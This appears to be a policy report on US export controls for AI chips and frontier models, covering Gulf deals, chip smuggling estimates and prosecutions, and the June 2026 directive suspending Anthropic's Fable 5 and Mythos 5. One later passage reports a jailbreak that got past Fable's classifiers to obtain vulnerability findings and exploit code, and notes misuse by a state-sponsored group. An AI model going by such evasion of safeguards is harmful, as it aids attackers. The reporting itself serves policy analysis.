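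Far fewer chips got through. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue. Those sales cannot have included most of the Hong Kong stockpile, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a fraction of the price of an H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

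### The bargaining argument

The case for selling chips this way is the strategy of leverage that Winter-Levy described in 2024. It rests on four premises:

1. The seller holds something scarce.
2. The buyer has no equal alternative.
3. The concession is worth more than the risk of selling.
4. The seller can enforce the concession.

Washington can bargain with chip sales only if the chips are scarce and the buyer can't get them elsewhere. Even then, it would do better to refuse the sale if the buyer's concession is worth too little or never arrives.

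Nvidia's chips are scarce. The company's revenue doubled in a year, and BIS would hardly have protected American customers from Chinese orders if there were enough chips for everyone. This scarcity makes deals harder for Washington, because a chip that goes to Doha is not available in Texas. Gulf buyers have ample money, but they need permission as much as they need hardware. Washington can grant as much permission as it likes, but each grant becomes a precedent for the next buyer. When Emirati officials approached the White House after the strikes on Iran began, they cited India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. Saudi Arabia can now cite the UAE. An industry source quoted in the Carnegie Endowment article feared that separate numbers for each country would cause offence by becoming a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington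 trusts each government.

The Gulf evidence on alternatives favours the argument. In 2024 Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips for China itself, so Beijing had few to offer anyone else. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment, waited months for licences and now plans to change its nationality, as a company with no good second supplier would. Saudi Arabia kept more options open. While American restrictions limited its chip purchases, it expanded joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and put $400 million into Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer. The dependence is also mutual, since American companies want the Gulf's capital, land and energy.

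The same premise fails for China. Chinese chips are not as good, but a buyer without an equal alternative can still refuse. Although Chinese technology companies want H200s and have customers waiting for the computing power, their government made the decision, and it would rather put up with a shortage now than rely on an American supplier later.

The concessions are hard to value. Qatar's $1.2 trillion pledge is more than five times its annual economic output, covers far more than AI, and was announced eighteen months before the chip agreement. Gulf funds invest heavily in the United States anyway, and nobody can say how much of the promised money is due to the chips. Other concessions are smaller but clearly required the buyer to give something up, such as when G42 broke with Chinese suppliers or Qatar agreed to let American operators run up to two-thirds of its chips.

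The risks on the other side are that someone will steal a model's weights, pass chips on to China or seize a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help over Iran does not show it can keep a data centre secure. This is a serious objection to trading chips for unrelated favours. Military support may be valuable to Washington, but unlike better guards and customer checks, it does not make the chips safer.

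Settling access by negotiation also makes it harder for outsiders to check why a particular company did well than it would be with a published threshold. In the July rule, BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts that MGX had paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. These events do not establish that MGX received favourable treatment in return for using the currency.

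In China's case the concession is mostly money. A 25 per cent tariff on the quarter's $2.4 billion would have raised at most $600 million, which is poor compensation if the H200 gives China's army or its AI developers a real advantage. If it does not, the tariff is just a tax on an American company's exports. A better defence of the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The chips are in Hong Kong because Beijing evidently takes this possibility seriously.

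Washington can enforce its conditions most easily while the buyer is still waiting for part of the order. Qatar's exports run through 2028, so BIS could withhold later batches if early ones were diverted. The April 2027 deadline gives it similar leverage over G42. Washington could also cut off either buyer for reasons other than diversion. The approval for the UAE's ministries and armed forces has no end date, so BIS would have to amend its rule to put pressure on them.

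American operators make enforcement easier, because they answer to American courts and have other business to lose. If G42 became American, US law would reach its owners more directly, but its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the local authorities could enter them. Investment promises are the hardest to enforce. They run for many years, and if Qatar fell behind on its promises, stopping the chip sales would mostly hurt the American companies due to receive two-thirds of the chips.

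### Misjudged leverage and delay

Winter-Levy warned that Washington could ask for too little and give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, or ask for too much and lose the sale, leave the market to China and alienate a possible partner. Winter-Levy also thought that Trump might not bargain very hard with Gulf leaders, given his good relations with many of them.

Washington seems to have asked too little of the UAE in the July terms, if one counts only the matching investment. The UAE's armed forces and two of its companies got chips without licences or limits, in exchange for a commitment the country had already made in 2025. The terms look more balanced if one counts the UAE's support during the war, but it gave that support before the rule appeared, so Washington was rewarding past help and gained no new obligation. Washington misjudged China in a different way. It set a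 tariff and a long list of conditions, but the conditions do not seem to have been the obstacle. Beijing objected to depending on American chips, and a lower tariff would not have changed that.

Delay can hurt the United States even when the deal succeeds. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials cited the long wait over Microsoft and G42 as evidence that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. Later negotiations were not obviously quicker. Qatar waited eighteen months, or about one and a half generations of AI hardware, between its partnership with Trump and its chip agreement. It still signed, which suggests that it had found nothing better in the meantime.

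Supporters of bargaining reply that a deal secures terms that a plain sale would not. An ordinary commercial sale, including the packages that the American AI Exports Program promotes, would have given G42 little reason to remove its Huawei equipment and would not have reserved most of Qatar's chips for American operators. They are right about those terms, but some others, such as security conditions, did not need a deal. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed its security conditions on every approved operator, in a published text that competitors and critics could read, while the Commerce Department's announcement gives Qatar's in one sentence.

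Negotiation is most useful for terms that concern a single buyer, such as its shareholding in a Chinese company or the equipment it has already installed. A general rule could not have been written around G42's suppliers, but it could have set the same security standard for Humain, G42 and QAI without making each of them wait to find out what Washington wanted.

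## Whether licensed chips stay where they are sent

Licences and negotiated deals both rely on chips staying with the buyers Washington approved. A Chinese company that cannot order chips directly may still get to use them if someone smuggles them into China, if a subsidiary buys them in another country, or if the company rents them remotely from a data centre abroad. Shipping the most advanced chips to China without a licence has been illegal since October 2022. Renting them remotely was generally lawful until November 2026. American officials disagree about whether subsidiaries needed a licence between May 2025 and May 2026.

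### Chips shipped into China

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started with the H100. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025, Allen found no public evidence of it before October 2023, when BIS tightened its controls. By early 2024, Allen's industry sources were describing large operations, and that summer people from eight separate networks gave journalists evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million each.

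The most detailed estimate of the total is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), which uses two approaches. On the export side, Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe went missing or left for China in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then guessed what share of diversion comes to light, choosing a median of about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, that share would imply a total of 1.1 million. After discounting for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, Epoch's median estimate is 530,000.

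The Chinese-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers in smuggled chips (roughly 40 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) covered only 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to the end of 2025.

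| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, export side | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, Chinese side | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

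The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria started from the CNAS number and Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS too. The export-side estimate is more independent, but two cases account for nine-tenths of its 282,000, and neither has yet been tried in court. The detection rate matters even more, because a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as 80 per cent. Epoch accepts that the evidence cannot show which is closer to the truth.

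Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia does. Customs offices also classify goods differently, which may explain some of the gap. If the whole gap were smuggled servers, at the price per unit of computing power in the largest American prosecution, it would represent about 180,000 H100 equivalents, or more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

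If Epoch's figure of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025 and about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. They would have three times the compute of all the H20s that China had legally imported by April 2025, for which Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion, and slightly more than the stockpile of licensed H200s that later built up in Hong Kong. Epoch finds that 28 per cent of the compute added since 2022 has ended up outside the United States, so smuggled chips would be roughly a tenth of the non-US total. That share is very approximate because the 3 and 28 per cent figures cover different periods.

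### The prosecutions

In November 2026 the American government counted seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Most of the alleged volume comes from one investigation. In March the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges over servers from an American manufacturer, which Epoch identifies as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, used false documents and deceived inspectors about where the equipment was. Epoch puts the sales to the front company at $2.5 billion. The indictment specifically traces $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, though prosecutors also claim that most of the servers the company ordered ended up there.

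A new version of the indictment followed on 8 December. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, and two of the people charged in March. One of those two is awaiting trial in New York, while Shao and the other defendant are fugitives.

Cases that have got further are much smaller. In one, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, about 1 per cent of the chips in Epoch's list of cases.

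### Megaspeed

The other big case in Epoch's total involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports up to 2025.

The Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026) confirms that the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

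Singapore had been investigating suspected false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that the then chief executive had committed an offence, but issued a warning for inaccurate statements about the executive's role in the company.

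The suspicion that chips are missing comes mainly from Bloomberg, which counted at least 136,000 Nvidia chips among Megaspeed's imports and reported that Nvidia had located about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that anyone sent the chips to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none went. Megaspeed says the reports are "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

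In December's indictment, prosecutors go beyond press reports. They allege that Shao concealed that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and no court has ruled on these claims. The claims also suggest that Epoch's total of 282,000 may count some servers twice, because in April Epoch treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate and added them together.

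McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of renting its chips to Chinese companies over the internet. Such rentals were generally legal before November 2026.

### Subsidiaries abroad

The licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies took effect in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved it to another section of the regulations, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied.

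A year later, an anonymous paper dated 29 May 2026 circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirms that such subsidiaries need a licence. BIS maintains that they always needed one. However, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some officials privately believed the administration's policy had left a gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence and very likely had done so.

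BIS has the better legal argument, since it had announced that it would stop enforcing a rule but never that it would drop a control older than that rule. But exporters had reason to be confused. The requirement appeared in only one text in force, which BIS had publicly promised not to enforce, and BIS took a year to clear this up.

Nobody has published a count of the chips involved. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report in which one person in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. If that is right, subsidiaries may have obtained about as many chips in a year as smugglers moved in two years. Epoch's estimate excludes the subsidiaries' chips because it covers only chips that physically entered China. The guidance stopped future sales, but until further notice BIS is letting data centres keep using chips they had already received without the proper licence.

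### Renting from abroad

A company that rents chips doesn't have to move them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers travelled to Malaysia to train models in data centres there and planned to bring the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 chips would have worked the same way on a much larger scale.

How much compute Chinese companies rent this way is unknown, and the uncertainty is far greater than for smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. It starts from the about 16 million held by the main American cloud companies, out of 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and considers how much is left after American labs have rented their share. Even the low end of the range matches Epoch's median for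 smuggling. Providers do not publish how much Chinese companies actually rent.

BIS began requiring licences for large rentals in November 2026, which may reduce them. Until then, hardware controls affected where Chinese companies did their computing much more than whether they did it.

### Inspections and investigators

BIS's traditional remedy is the end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer to see whether the chips are there. C4ADS wants these checks to continue after the sale, with closer cooperation between BIS and governments in the region. A single visit shows only where the chips were that day. Part of the March indictment concerns inspectors who allegedly saw the wrong equipment.

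Checks and prosecutions both require investigators, and the cases so far suggest that there are too few investigators or that they work too slowly. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025. By 10 November 2026 it had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Six investigations seem few compared with the seventy to a hundred dealers that reporters found in China in 2024.

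A rough calculation shows why detection matters. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million worth of servers would gain $50 million to $100 million before expenses. If investigators catch one scheme in four, and only after the sale, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to $400 million before smuggling stops paying on average. Doubling the detection rate would halve the penalty needed. The Commerce Department boasts of an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties across its export cases, but a fine does little to deter a fugitive or a shell company with no assets. More investigators would probably do more, and the threat of prison also matters for anyone an American court can reach.

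### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to have a way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose inspections, statements from companies or an electronic location check.

An electronic check can use the travel time of a signal to test how far away a chip is. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Johor, just across the water, could reply within a few milliseconds, but the round trip to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has extracted its key, but a slow one proves little because a busy network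 also causes delays.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and he wants the bill to pass, but it does weaken the claim that tracking is technically impossible.

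By contrast, the blogger Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. The version that a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections, although surprise ones would be harder to prepare for, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement. Both complaints seem fair, the second because a year is about one generation of chips.

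The bill is close to becoming law. Congressional negotiators included it in the annual defence bill text they released on 8 December 2026, along with two other bills on chip exports to China, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. As of 9 December, the text still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures a few days earlier.

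Location checks would help only against smuggling. A chip that ByteDance rents in Johor would pass, as would one that a Chinese subsidiary bought for its own data centre there, because both are where their owners said they would be.

### Screening customers

For rentals and subsidiaries, the remedy is to identify the customer. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales already requires applicants to list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The November rule puts a similar duty on data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such screening the US government cannot know how China uses American compute, let alone limit that use. That is a good reason to collect the information even if BIS approves most rentals.

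Screening depends on ownership records, which can be poor. C4ADS investigated Megaspeed's ownership and could conclude only that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A data-centre operator in Thailand with a hundred customers to screen is unlikely to find out more.

Host governments have to do much of this work. In March 2025 the US government asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that entered the country, and Malaysia set up a task force. That July it introduced its own controls on AI chips. Stricter checks put Malaysia's server manufacturing at risk as well as its data centres. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) described Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer with large server factories in Malaysia, as particularly exposed. Supermicro alone could make 5,000 server racks a month in Johor.

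Singapore complains that it received "limited information or assistance" after asking the American authorities for help with Megaspeed in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). BIS now threatens countries with penalties for tolerating evasion, which is hard to do while withholding evidence they could use to stop it.

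### Failure or friction

The share of China's compute that arrived illegally, which may be a third, is a poor measure of whether hardware controls have failed, because it rises whenever legal sales fall. If legal sales stopped and China made no chips of its own, the share would be 100 per cent even if only one chip were smuggled.

A better comparison is between the compute China has and what it would have had without controls. Nobody can observe the latter, but China has little compute for such a large economy. Epoch finds that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, against 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei cannot fill the gap, since Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. American controls are only partly responsible, because Beijing has itself discouraged purchases of H20s and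 held up H200s.

Defenders of the controls reply that they can be worth having even if some chips get through, as long as they make chips expensive and slow to get. This argument is strong for smuggled chips, which sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, so a given budget buys only half to two-thirds as many. Smuggled chips also tend to come in small lots. Dealers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time and one for 2,000, whereas a frontier developer wants 100,000 in one place.

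The same defence is much weaker for rentals and subsidiaries. Customers using these routes could pay roughly the ordinary price, and ByteDance could plan to use 36,000 of Nvidia's newest chips in a single cluster. For a Chinese company trying to build a frontier model, both routes were better than the black market, and until 2026 the US government did little to restrict them.

A military laboratory needs far fewer chips than a very large cluster does. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. BIS's earliest controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from such users, and controls that let a few per cent through cannot do that. Slowing the construction of very large clusters is a more realistic aim, and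 the November rule extends that aim to rented chips.

Buyers who obeyed the rules also face costs and delays. If roughly a tenth of the compute outside the United States has been diverted, most of the rest belongs to such buyers. A Malaysian hospital group that wants its own servers must now wait for a licence because other people's chips went missing in transit through Johor.

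## Restricting who may use the models themselves

Access to a hosted model is easier to restrict than access to a chip in Johor because the provider can monitor and close accounts without a physical inspection, although the provider still has to know who is behind each account.

According to an article on the legal website Just Security, controls on model weights, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, do not cover the text and code a model produces, which users can get with just an account. A restriction on use therefore has to be applied user by user, and sometimes request by request.

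Developers do most of this screening themselves. Since June 2026 the US government has also taken part, both before and after a model's release.

### What developers do

The simplest tool is a list of supported countries. Anthropic has one and restricts sales elsewhere, as the blog lovefeyon notes. A company can roughly enforce such a list using information it already has, such as a customer's billing address and the location of their internet connection. But software that disguises a user's location is cheap, and a billing address does not show who works at a company.

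Developers can also vary what different users may do with the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In Fable, small automated systems called classifiers scan each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who gets slightly past them will usually still get nothing dangerous. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix software weaknesses. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security researchers and companies.

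RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, traces these schemes back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study the effects of each version. Because OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, it could delay a release but not withdraw one. With a hosted model, a developer can give a hundred organisations access, monitor their use, and then add more or remove some.

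### The preview before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a formal part in this process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials sixty days to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The developer can then give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

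The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already agreed in May to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026), and it had older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The order added an official designation for the most capable models and gave the government a role in choosing their first users.

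The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds several weaknesses in the scheme. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and thirty days might be too short to find the risks. Holding sensitive details of the most powerful models together in federal systems would also make those systems a target for hackers.

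Officials showed the finished framework to a few companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the preview the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it might prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

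The framework leaves out open models, so the government reviews models that developers can still withdraw but not open ones, which they can never withdraw. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That clause limits only the powers the section creates. The Commerce Department already had other powers under export law, and used them ten days later.

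### The directive of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), it required an individual licence for any export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement included "deemed exports", in which a foreigner gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but no company could do that for every foreign user of a mass-market product, so the letter was in practice a ban.

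Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which draws on a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The company later said the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business also sold access to the models. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

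When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the order lifted. If the results are right, though, Chinese military intelligence could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Parts of the NSA, the agency Trump had just asked to judge frontier models, also lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

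Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies an "is informed" letter as the probable legal tool. In such a letter, the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has regularly sent these letters to chip companies about specific customers in China, but it had never before used one to bar every foreigner in the world from using a product.

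Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask about the legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had skipped the public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could resume. A group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos also urged the administration to reverse the order, in an open letter described by Tech Policy Press.

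Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed more than 100 American institutions, named in an annex, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic says the controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this publicly (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Project Glasswing partners |
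| 12 June | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| 26 June | Still suspended | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved US institutions; other partners waiting |

Fable had been on sale for three days before it was suspended for nearly three weeks. Mythos took longer to return abroad. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve international partners, but it was still coordinating with the government over them, and the government still had a say in who got the model.

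### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when Lutnick sent the letter, and found both extremely strong.

The company also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help test them. It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

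Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could already do the same. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to debate in June.

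The published commitments do not give the government a veto. Lutnick's letter of 26 June says only that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with officials. It had planned a general launch but held back because the government asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sees this as licensing in all but name, because no developer could ignore such a request two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but its inference is reasonable, since OpenAI said publicly that it was changing its plans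 at the government's request.

### Why nationality made a poor filter

The directive depended on whether a user was a foreign national, which Anthropic could not readily check. Location does not settle this, because an Indian engineer may work in California and an American engineer in Bangalore. One corporate account may serve staff of twenty nationalities, and an application built on Fable may pass on questions from people who have no dealings with Anthropic.

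Even a good check of users' nationality would have left Anthropic exposed. The company says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreigners and the check wrongly let through one in a thousand, 100,000 people would have been using the model in breach of an order that threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic had no time to build any check, so it could comply safely only by cutting off Americans as well.

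Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. The order shut out Chinese military intelligence, but it also shut out British staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. It did not cover American criminals. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Washington had a narrower concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Closing that company's account would have addressed this concern.

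The letter of 26 June was more workable because it listed organisations. Their foreign employees could use Mythos too, as could Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check nationalities. The chip rules are similarly based on companies and where they are headquartered. A list of organisations suits a specialist security tool with about a hundred users, but no official could draw one up to cover everyone who uses a general assistant.

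The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Companies that recorded nationality could obey a future order without cutting off every user, but they would have to collect and protect identity documents from a very large number of people who pose no risk.

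### The case for vetted access

Choosing users by what they do and how far the developer can trust them avoids much of this trouble. Supporters of this approach point to three benefits.

One way to restrict use is to monitor customers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for thirty days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admits hurts its standing with customers. Monitoring does not always catch misuse in time. Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Vetting customers would have made it harder for the group to get an account.

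A developer that hosts its model can also change or withdraw it. When Anthropic added its new classifier, the classifier covered every Fable user at once, which would be impossible with downloaded copies.

Finally, vetted access gives defenders a head start. A power company in Project Glasswing can use Mythos to find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have a model as capable. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse to check reported vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, which would help organisations outside the programme. RUSI accepts much of this case and sees good reasons to give vetted experts more capable versions of a model, including versions without guardrails.

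### RUSI's objections

RUSI mainly objects to "securitisation", a term from security studies. Officials securitise an issue when they present it as a threat so urgent that a small group must decide it outside ordinary politics, with less debate and disclosure than usual. RUSI agrees that frontier AI deserves attention from security agencies, but objects to letting a few people decide who may use the models on terms that nobody else can see.

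One result is that access tiers are inconsistent across developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whom to admit to their security programmes, and some researchers do not know exactly what kind of access they have. Independent evaluators have a similar problem, because the EU's code of practice asks developers to give them "appropriate access" without defining it. Some variation is defensible, since models differ and each developer bears the consequences of its own vetting, but this does not justify withholding the criteria from applicants or refusing them a way to appeal. RUSI concedes that formal standards would take a long time, and suggests that governments and developers start by publishing what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to do.

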